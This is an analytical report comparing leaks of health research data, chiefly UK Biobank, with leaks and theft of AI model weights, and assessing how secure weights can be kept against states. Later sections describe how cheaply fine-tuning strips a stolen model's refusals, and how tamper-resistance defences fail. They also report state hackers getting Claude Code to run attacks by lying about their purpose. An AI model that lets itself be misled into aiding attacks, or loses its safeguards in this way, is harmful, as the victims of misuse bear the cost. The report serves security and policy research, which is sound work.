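The documented harm so far is mostly to trust and research. UK Biobank set out to write to about 425,000 volunteers, by email or, failing that, by post. This took until 7 May, and volunteers who had already heard the news from the media were especially unhappy. By 22 May, 158 people had confirmed their withdrawal, about 1 in 2,700 of those it could contact. Earlier press stories about Chinese researchers using the data had led to 166 withdrawals, so the reaction to the sale listings was smaller than one might expect.

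Researchers lost more, because on 23 April UK Biobank shut the platform, stopped every analysis in progress and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. Some wrote back about thesis deadlines and funded projects.

UK Biobank tightened its planned export rules over the following months. In April it intended to cap the size of exported files and monitor exports daily, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). By June it had decided to keep the platform closed until it could check outputs. Collins later announced that the platform would reopen in phases from September, with no exports allowed at first. Staff would then check a limited number of results by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. UK Biobank estimates that checking everything by hand would take around 80 full-time staff.

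The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October Collins said that an independent security company had found that the platform met its security requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control NHS data. It was still waiting when Caixin reported on it on 13 November in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By December the reopening seemed to be close or under way, since the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to hear about a "staged reopening" on the 16th.

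The investigation established how the data left, but not what motivated the sellers or who stood to benefit. It led to bans and nine recommendations, all of which UK Biobank accepted. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude from this that oversight has to continue after a researcher gains access, with institutions accountable for where the data goes next. Such oversight would have helped with the 700 missing confirmations, but would have been less useful against a copy on an unknown person's laptop.

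### Two leaked language models

Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024. Both are far behind current models, but they remain the clearest examples of what happens when weights leak.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion learned numbers, or parameters. It sent the weights to academics and other researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Like UK Biobank under its old arrangement, Meta vetted applicants and bound them by contract but had very little control afterwards. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta has never publicly named the person responsible.

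The link was for BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file can also pass pieces of it to others. BitTorrent has no central server to shut down, and the file remains available while enough people keep sharing it. One person proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page, ostensibly to save the company bandwidth.

Meta sent takedown requests to websites, including a copyright notice to GitHub in March. The notice concerned a repository containing a short program that made the weights easier to download, but not the weights themselves. Much like UK Biobank with the Xianyu listings, Meta could remove something that led people to the files, but the files stayed where they were. Meta's copyright claim was also more doubtful than most owners' claims, since it is unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in numbers that a training process produced.

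People soon put the weights to use. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta with concerns that the model could be used for fraud, malware and harassment. There seems to be no well-documented serious crime that depended on the leaked copy. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most commercial uses, so keeping the first model secret no longer protected much.

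The Mistral leak began on 28 January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hobbyists noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best model, which the company offered only through its own service. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. The files held a compressed version of that model with a watermark, a hidden mark that helps an owner identify its model.

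Mensch suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand removal. He may have been taking the leak in good humour, or he may have recognised that a takedown could achieve little after three days. Users had already begun converting the files to other formats, and they later merged the model with other models. A search for exact copies of the original file would miss those versions, much as UK Biobank's block on its own files missed the altered data.

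A watermark can help an owner trace a leak, and analysts used UK Biobank's code numbers in the same way to match screenshots to projects. Tracing may discourage future leaks, or at least help the owner identify whom to stop supplying, but it does not recover the leaked copies.

### The breach at Fireworks AI

In the most recent case, outside intruders breached Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026, the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. On 23 October, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The company said they used the provider the next day "to reach Fireworks development machines" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

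According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, Fireworks said in its first notice that it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November the company updated the notice to say that, for a limited set of accounts, the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", where "secrets" means passwords and similar credentials. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links this finding to the early October intrusion, while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, gives a single list of what was reached across both intrusions.

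"Incomplete" could mean that the models had not finished training, or that the intruders reached only some of the files. A model near the end of its training may work quite well, but one with several layers missing is close to useless without a lot of repair. Many of the models were probably customers' versions of open-weight models, since serving and adapting these is a large part of such a company's business. A thief who took one of these would gain the customer's fine-tuning, but could have downloaded the rest for free.

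Fireworks revoked the affected credentials, isolated systems and notified customers and the police. One customer, the software company Notion, disconnected from Fireworks and deleted all its data there. These steps protect against another theft, but they do not affect files the intruders may already have copied.

The clearest reported harm to people outside Fireworks came from records. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's customer workspaces, and that most could not be linked to a particular customer. Nobody has reported a crime that used the incomplete models.

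The intruders may have had little interest in weights anyway. Fireworks connects the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal a company's access to AI models, resell it and leave the company with the bill. Google's investigators saw charges above $100,000 in a day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. A stolen login is more convenient than stolen weights for a criminal who just wants to run a good model, because it comes with access to the hardware. But the provider's safeguards still apply, and the victim can cancel the login. A thief who wants to retrain a model to stop it refusing requests, or to use it without its developer being able to monitor it, needs the weights.

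### No confirmed theft from a frontier developer

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Fireworks hosts other companies' models and has not said that any of the affected models was a frontier model. Hugging Face also suffered an intrusion in July 2026, which it attributed to an autonomous AI agent system. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

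This is weaker reassurance than it sounds. Suppose a theft of weights becomes public with probability *d*, separately for each theft. If *N* thefts have happened, the chance that the public has heard of none is

(1 − *d*)^*N*

With three thefts and a *d* of 80%, the chance that none is reported is under 1%, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence against three thefts. If *d* is only 10%, that chance is about 73%, and a lack of reports is almost no evidence either way. Both values of *d* are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one.

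The number of recorded leaks may well understate theft by the most capable thieves. UK Biobank had tools to look for exposed data, but none of them found the Xianyu listings. An independent expert who reviewed the case thought the charity might never have found out without the anonymous email. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the weights in public. A spy agency would have no reason to do that, and states do steal files to keep for themselves, as in the theft of US government personnel records revealed in 2015.

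Companies may also choose not to disclose a breach. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, in part because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Even so, the episode suggests that leaks of personal records may be over-represented among publicly known leaks, because the people in the records often have a right to be told. Leaked weights contain no such records unless the model has memorised personal data.

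A handful of cases is therefore too few to estimate how often either kind of leak happens or to judge which does more damage. The cases are also weak evidence on whether insiders or outsiders are more often responsible. People who had or borrowed legitimate access seem to account for the leaks at UK Biobank, Meta and Mistral, but these leaks may have come to light simply because those people advertised what they took.

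### Who can use a copy, and against whom

| Leak | Who let the data or weights out | How copies could spread | What the owner did | Harm publicly shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, Xianyu | Apparently colleagues of approved researchers | Direct from sellers, possibly by cloud storage | Removed listings, requested deletion, closed the platform | Withdrawals, lost trust, halted research |
| UK Biobank, GitHub | Approved researchers, by accident | Public downloads | Sent copyright notices, suspended access | Exposure, with no known unwilling identification |
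| LLaMA, 2023 | Unknown, after release to approved researchers | BitTorrent | Sent takedown requests | No well-documented serious crime |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee | Public downloads | Asked for credit | No well-documented serious crime |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Outside intruders | Unknown | Revoked credentials, notified customers | Exposed chat transcripts |

Leaked model weights and leaked personal records seem equally hard to recall. An owner can find some copies, persuade some holders to delete them and make the rest harder to find, but cannot prove that none remain. UK Biobank's records are as irretrievable as leaked weights, so irreversibility does not make weight leaks uniquely dangerous. How long each copy stays harmful is a separate question.

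Fewer people can use leaked model weights than leaked personal records, though this difference is less reliable than it might seem. Anyone with an ordinary computer can open a table of patients, but running a model takes enough memory to hold its weights. At two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA model needs 65 billion × 2 = 130 gigabytes, far more than a normal laptop has. Rounding each parameter to half a byte cuts this to about 33 gigabytes, and the smallest model to 3.5, which is why Gerganov's software could run the smallest one on a laptop within about a week of the leak. Current frontier models are probably much larger, so fewer people with a copy could run one well.

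However, a person can use a stolen model without having a copy. One group with servers could run it and sell access to thousands of customers, and the LLMjacking trade already has resellers and buyers. The need for hardware limits how many groups can run the model, but it may do little to limit how many people use it. In the weights formula, the number of attempts *A* therefore depends on everyone who can reach a working copy, including people who could never run one themselves.

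A more dependable difference is that leaked personal records can harm the people in them, while leaked weights can be used to harm anyone. The recorded leaks are consistent with this but don't test it, because none is known to have involved a frontier model and none has led to a documented case of someone being harmed by misused weights.

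## Evidence of what states want from records and weights

Public evidence only partly supports the argument that weights should be guarded more strictly than microdata because hostile states want weights and have little use for research records. No recorded leak of weights is known to be the work of a state, and one of the most famous thefts that officials have blamed on a state was of personal records.

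### The theft of US personnel records

In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles human resources for the federal government, announced that intruders had copied the personnel files of about 4.2 million current and former employees. It soon reported a second theft, of background-check records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for a check, often to get a security clearance, and most of the rest were their spouses or partners. The intruders also took the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people.

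Applicants for a security clearance fill in a form of more than 100 pages, with questions about relatives, foreign friends, debts, drug use and some kinds of mental health treatment. The government uses this information to judge who might be open to bribery or blackmail, and anyone who stole the answers could use them to choose targets.

James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect that same month, and Attorney General William Barr blamed China in 2020. China denied responsibility and said it had arrested criminal hackers over the breach. US officials have published little of their evidence, though few outside experts seem to doubt their conclusion.

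The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. CIA officers abroad often pose as diplomats. OPM held background checks on real diplomats but not on CIA staff, so anyone who compared the embassy's staff list with the stolen files could suspect the people missing from the files. The records formula includes only harm to people in the file, so it would leave out the danger to these officers.

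In 2020 the journalist Zach Dorfman reported in Foreign Policy that Chinese intelligence had been quickly identifying undercover CIA officers in Africa and Europe since about 2013, and that US officials suspected it was combining stolen datasets to do so. A congressional investigation found that intruders copied the Office of Personnel Management's background checks in mid-2014, so the earliest identifications must have relied on other data. Still, the report is much better evidence of a state using stolen records than any public evidence of a state using stolen weights.

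### Would records without names be as useful?

Much of the value of OPM's files came from the names, because a spy agency usually starts with a person and looks for information about them. In 2018 intruders copied the details of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics in Singapore, and repeatedly looked up the prime minister's records. Singapore's government said the attack resembled the work of state-linked groups. An intruder can't directly look up a particular person in a file without names.

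The share of the population that a file covers also matters. UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers are about 0.7% of the UK's population. If British officials volunteered at the same rate as everyone else, a foreign agency with a list of 1,000 of them could expect about 7 (1,000 × 0.007) to be in the file, and would still have to work out which rows were theirs. The method that endangered the CIA officers would fail, because nearly everyone is missing from UK Biobank. It could work on a tax or hospital file that covers the whole population, and some enclaves hold such files.

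A state may also be better than a criminal at identifying the people in a file without names. This requires a second file that has names, and whoever holds the OPM files has dates and places of birth for millions of Americans. If that state obtained a nameless American health file with the same fields, it could match the records of everyone who appears in both. The intelligence value of a nameless file therefore depends on what else the thief has stolen, which the office running the enclave cannot know.

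Some uses of personal records don't require names. In 2021 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that large collections of health and genetic data could help China's biotechnology and AI industries. A company looking for genes that raise the risk of epilepsy, for example, doesn't need to know who the patients are. But it has less reason to steal the data, because it can often apply for access. UK Biobank had been legally supplying data to Chinese researchers for years before the Xianyu listings.

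A record in research microdata is therefore probably worth less to a spy agency than a personnel record. The gap is likely wide for a small survey and narrow for a detailed national register.

### Official limits on bulk personal data

American officials have decided that removing names is not enough to make data safe from foreign states. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits the bulk personal data that Americans may sell or otherwise make available to six "countries of concern", including China and Russia, or to people and companies tied to them. It applies even if the data is anonymised, de-identified or encrypted. The amount that counts as bulk depends on the type of data:

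| Type of data | The rule applies to data on more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

The rule bans some deals, including data brokerage, and allows others, such as employing someone from a listed country, only under set security measures. A file on 500,000 American patients would be 50 times the health threshold, even with names removed. The limits also suggest which data the department considers most sensitive, since the strictest applies to genomes and the loosest to identifiers such as names and passport numbers. Names are easy to get elsewhere, but a genome is hard to get, never changes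 and also gives information about relatives.

The rule exempts research funded by federal grants, which might have left a large gap in protection for microdata. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, closed part of that gap the same month by barring institutions in the listed countries from its controlled-access databases.

The UK has taken a less strict approach. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, published in July 2026, sets out how government-funded organisations should decide who gets access to human genomic data. It refers them to existing cyber and personnel security requirements and lists issues to consider for applications from abroad. Officials thus expect data holders to weigh foreign applications, whereas the American rules automatically reject many of them.

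Such rules are evidence of what officials fear. They may be based on classified knowledge of what foreign states have done, or only on caution after the OPM breach. Either way, two governments with large intelligence services treat research data as something a hostile state might want.

### How RAND classifies attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the fullest public study of who might steal weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 routes to the weights, including unpatched software, bribery, hidden listening devices and armed break-ins. RAND generally included a route only if there was evidence that someone had used it in a real attack. It made exceptions for some AI-specific routes because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, and for a few advanced routes because several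 experts vouched for secret cases.

RAND sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also needs everything in SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and professionals who attack at random | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | None specified |
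| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

RAND describes a standard state operation as involving about 100 specialists and up to $10 million, and a top-priority one as involving about 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. A leading state can mount more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. An enclave that keeps out standard operations may therefore be safe most of the time, until a government decides that the model inside is worth a top-priority operation.

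The experts scored how feasible each route was for each category of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company with only basic security. They judged eight routes probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. Any enclave should worry about two routes on the list: planting a job candidate and using access that the organisation approved. A visiting researcher could either catch problems the developer overlooks or be an example of the second route.

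These scores are useful evidence of what states can do, but they don't show that any state wants weights, because RAND's question assumed that the attacker wanted them. RAND asked the experts to judge whether an attack would succeed, including whether the attacker would accept its costs "when necessary to steal model weights".

The scores are also informal. Many experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND describes the results as a rough "center of mass" of opinion. The experts agreed reasonably well about amateurs and criminals but not about states. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time. The experts widely agreed that insiders were a major risk, which fits the leaks at UK Biobank and Mistral.

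Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. If they are right, the chance that a theft becomes publicly known (*d*) is low for states, and the lack of a confirmed state theft of frontier weights is only weak evidence that none has happened.

Attackers' abilities and defenders' standards have both changed since 2024. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation. RAND's categories are based on the assumption that a large operation takes many skilled people. If AI can replace some of them, criminals may gain abilities that the experts expected only states to have. The SL5 standard, published in 2026, turns RAND's top level into detailed requirements,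 but meeting them is harder than publishing them. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the measures were not designed to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

The Claude Code attacks are also direct evidence that state hackers want to use frontier models. The hackers used ordinary accounts and got the model to do the work by lying about what the work was for.

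### Six Chinese companies and distillation

The US government's main complaint about China and American models is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

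In a joint advisory in September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. American developers block users in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers called "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams to save money. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies also say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

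The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is much weaker than saying that the government ordered the campaigns or received anything from them. Wanting to catch up with competitors is reason enough for a company to copy them.

Some details in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Most of the others also appeared after R1's first release in January 2025. Perhaps the agencies had later updates of R1 and V3 in mind. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that the company could have downloaded. These problems don't make the general accusation implausible, but the agencies published their conclusions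 without the supporting logs, so outsiders can't check which details are wrong.

Distillation makes it harder to estimate how much a state would pay for stolen weights. RAND had already included it among the 38 routes, because an attacker with a good enough imitation doesn't need to steal the original. NSA, CISA and FBI believe that distillation has significantly shortened the Chinese companies' development times and cut their costs. If so, the campaigns show that demand for the abilities of American models is strong, and that Chinese companies can meet some of it without access to the weights.

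### The prosecution of a former Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists designs for Google's AI chips and networking cards, and software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but mentions no model weights. According to the indictment, Ding copied text into a notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. This method would not work for a file of weights that takes up terabytes.

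Meanwhile, Ding was founding an AI company in China. He wrote in his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing power. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

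On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

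The State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October. Ding is appealing his remaining convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and China has objected to the sanctions on five companies linked to him (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

The case is good evidence that an insider can take valuable AI secrets for a year without being caught. It is no longer good evidence of state espionage, although a state can benefit from a thief with entirely private motives.

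### Know-how that fits in a conversation

Ding's documents belong to a category of AI secrets that an enclave for weights might do little to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to the techniques and design knowledge that developers use to build better models. It cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)).

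A large file is easier to guard than a small one because moving it takes longer and looks more suspicious. Frontier weights take up terabytes, while a table of 500,000 patients might fit on a memory stick. An important AI technique may take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in a May 2025 RAND workshop said that some of the most valuable ideas in AI could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

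Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways such knowledge could leak, and their experts rated the human ones as highly feasible for every category of attacker. They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, where few people know the whole of any secret. This is harder on researchers than locking up a file, because they need to talk to each other to do their work. At the highest levels, it might restrict travel and communication.

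Stolen weights give a thief what the RAND team calls "immediate, deployable capability", but only from one model, whereas a thief with enough chips, data and engineers can apply a stolen training method to every model they build afterwards. A criminal group would therefore probably choose the weights, while a large state with its own AI industry might prefer the method or want both.

This creates a problem for weight enclaves that data enclaves hardly have. An economist who remembers the Kirkwall vet's row after leaving the ONS enclave has learned one person's secrets, but the other rows are still safe. If an auditor leaves a weight enclave remembering an unusual feature of the model's design, that knowledge may be worth more than the weights file. Inspecting the material the auditor takes out would not prevent this.

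### Export controls on weights and access

The US came close to controlling exports of weights in 2025. In January, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to much of the world. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which very few had reached, and exempted open-weight models. On 13 May, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

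The US had put its limits on bulk personal data into force only five weeks earlier. The department's stated objection was that the rule would burden companies and hold back innovation, so the two decisions probably don't show that the government worried more about foreign states getting health records than weights. This is a reason not to treat regulation as a ranking of what adversaries want.

By 2026 officials were also worried about access. The Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concerned foreigners who would only send prompts, and it is unclear whether answering them counts as an export. Such an order is also hard to enforce, because a developer sees an account and a payment method, and the transfer stations exist to disguise both. Moonshot's alleged use of Fable 5 illustrates the difficulty, although the agencies don't specify whether it came before or after the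 order.

Export controls do little to stop spies and mainly restrain people who obey the law, including developers deciding where to store weights and enclave operators deciding whom to admit. Under the 2025 rule, an operator who gave a foreign auditor a copy of a model might have needed a licence. One who kept the weights on a server in the US and returned only the model's answers would have been much less likely to need one.

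### Interest shown and theft shown

States might want several things from an AI developer or a data office, and the evidence for each is of a different quality.

| Asset | Public evidence of interest | Public evidence of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Records with names | Strong | Strong: OPM, which US officials blame on China |
| Research records without names | Mostly official fears | Leaks, with no state purpose shown |
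| Answers from frontier models | Strong: distillation and the Claude Code attacks | Alleged use through disguised accounts |
| Designs and know-how | Strong among companies | Ding's convictions, with no state purpose proved |
| Frontier model weights | Inferred from demand for answers and know-how | None among the recorded leaks |

The claim that states want weights and not records is therefore wrong about records in general and unproven for de-identified records. States do seem likely to want weights. A state whose hackers already use frontier models, and whose companies work hard to imitate them, would presumably like to have the originals, though how hard it would try depends on how difficult they are to get.

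### Can anyone keep a determined state out?

Some people in AI think that defending weights against the most capable states is hopeless, or would slow research too much to be worth attempting. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, calls them "security doomers" in his early 2025 post *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, and takes their case seriously. He points out that attackers need to succeed only once, that AI software depends on code and equipment from many suppliers, and that staff resent even ordinary precautions. The OPM breach is one of his first examples of failure. He also accepts that no company could tolerate a security measure that halved the pace of its research or annoyed all its researchers into leaving for a competitor.

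Brundage's answer is to defend less and concentrate on the weights. He accepts that ideas and product plans will leak, but weights are huge, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, even inside the companies. Writing down a trillion parameters at one per second would take about 32,000 years (Brundage says hundreds of thousands). Computers are much faster, but a developer can design a data centre's external connections so that prompts and answers pass easily but a terabyte file does not.

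He doesn't claim that this would make theft impossible. The aim is to make stealing a model cost more than building an equivalent one. If an attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, a successful theft costs *C*/*p* on average. A state that cares only about cost would steal when

*C*/*p* < *B*

where *B* is the cost of building an equally good model, including the cost of the delay. Take an operation at RAND's $1 billion limit and an invented success rate of 50%. A theft then costs $2 billion on average, which is a bargain if an equivalent model would cost $5 billion and a waste of money if it would cost $500 million. Good security raises *C* and lowers *p*, so it can deter a state that it could not reliably stop.

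The doomers reasonably reply that *C* may be much lower than it looks. RAND notes that states build up tools and access over years and reuse them, so one more operation costs them far less than it would a newcomer. *B* is also rising. Brundage himself expected training runs to cost more than Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost about $1 billion. As models become more expensive, security has to improve to keep theft unprofitable.

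Distillation gives states less reason to steal weights. If a state's companies can get most of a model's abilities for a few million dollars' worth of prompts, an expensive theft makes little sense. Brundage doubts that distillation will always be good enough, and thinks some attackers will still want the actual weights. A state would want them if it meant to remove the model's refusals or run it where no American company could watch.

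His examples of successful security are less convincing than his point about size. One is nuclear weapons, which governments have kept from thieves for decades. But a thief would have to take the warhead itself rather than a copy, so its owner would notice. He also cites the secret keys that websites use to prove their identity, which companies keep in special hardware. These keys are more like weights, because they are files in constant use that almost nobody needs to see. But an owner can revoke a stolen key and issue a new one, which isn't possible with stolen weights.

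The keys also have a less encouraging history than Brundage suggests. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that used such keys to vouch for websites, and made its systems sign hundreds of false certificates. Someone then used one of the certificates to spy on Gmail users in Iran. The intruders didn't need to take the keys because they could use them on DigiNotar's own systems. A weight enclave could fail in the same way if the wrong person got to use the model, even if no files left the enclave.

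## Experiments on what a holder of stolen weights can do

Stolen weights are only useful to a thief who can run them. RAND lists only two other requirements for doing so: the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) and enough computing power for inference.

The architecture is probably not much of an obstacle to a thief. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many of a developer's engineers need to know. A thief may also be able to work it out from the weights file. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief can't always recover the whole architecture this way and also needs some understanding of machine learning. Nevo called these difficulties "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

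Inference is cheap too. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. (RAND converts this to $0.0065 per word, but must mean per thousand words.) At that rate, 1,000 threatening letters of 300 words each would take about 400,000 tokens and cost about $2. By comparison, training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million.

### Renting the hardware for a trillion parameters

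The cost per word is low partly because one server can answer many requests at once. But the thief has to load the whole model into memory before the server can answer any of them.

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300, a current specialised AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Thunder Compute (2026), a company that rents out such chips. A thief therefore needs four B300s to hold the weights in memory. Together they have 1,152 gigabytes, which leaves 152 for the text the model is working on and its intermediate calculations.

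The going rate to rent a B300 GPU was $10.85 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table applies that rate to models of different sizes. The sizes are illustrative, because developers of closed frontier models rarely publish theirs.

| Model | Memory for the weights | B300 chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
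| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 2 | $21.70 |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 4 | $43.40 |
| 5 trillion parameters, one byte each | 5,000 GB | 18 | $195.30 |

Hourly prices per chip in Thunder Compute's October list range from $7.10 to $17.80 at Amazon's cloud service, so four chips could cost from $28 to $71 an hour. The cloud company Nebius raised its B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

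A server with eight of these chips would cost about $760,000 to rent for a year at the November rate. That is a small sum for a state, and many companies and established criminal groups could afford it. The $100,000 a day in charges that some LLMjackers ran up would rent about 48 such servers. Renting four chips for five hours would cost about $217, which even one person could afford.

Cost therefore excludes fewer people than one might expect. Lack of skill probably excludes more, because the thief has to split the model across several chips and get unfamiliar software to run it, though a public coding model could help with that. Chips are also in short supply, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* likens renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". The shortage is a bigger problem for a company that wants thousands of chips than for a thief who wants four.

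### How long refusals survive

Stolen weights retain the developer's safety training, which makes the model refuse some requests, but a thief can remove it cheaply. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. Retraining a trillion-parameter model would cost more, but still a tiny fraction of what its developer spent on it.

Users can even weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless material weakened a model's safeguards, sometimes without standard tests detecting it. It also mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it, so a contract may not prevent misuse much better than refusals do.

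Some researchers have tried to train models to resist tampering. In the 2025 conference paper *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested two of the best-known methods. The inventors of each method had reported that it withstood a wide range of attacks. Qi and colleagues found that small changes to those attacks, sometimes just a different random order of the training examples, defeated each method. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious.

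A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Attackers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and it resisted more than ten times better than models with earlier defences. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Its main drawbacks were that it also removed many harmless documents and that the model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

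Filtering doesn't always work, and Casper and colleagues cite a version that made no difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss. They think it works best for whole fields of science and badly for general behaviour, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. Filtering is especially awkward for hacking because defenders need nearly the same knowledge as attackers. A developer that sells its model to biologists and security companies has a strong reason to leave such knowledge in, so a stolen frontier model probably contains much of it.

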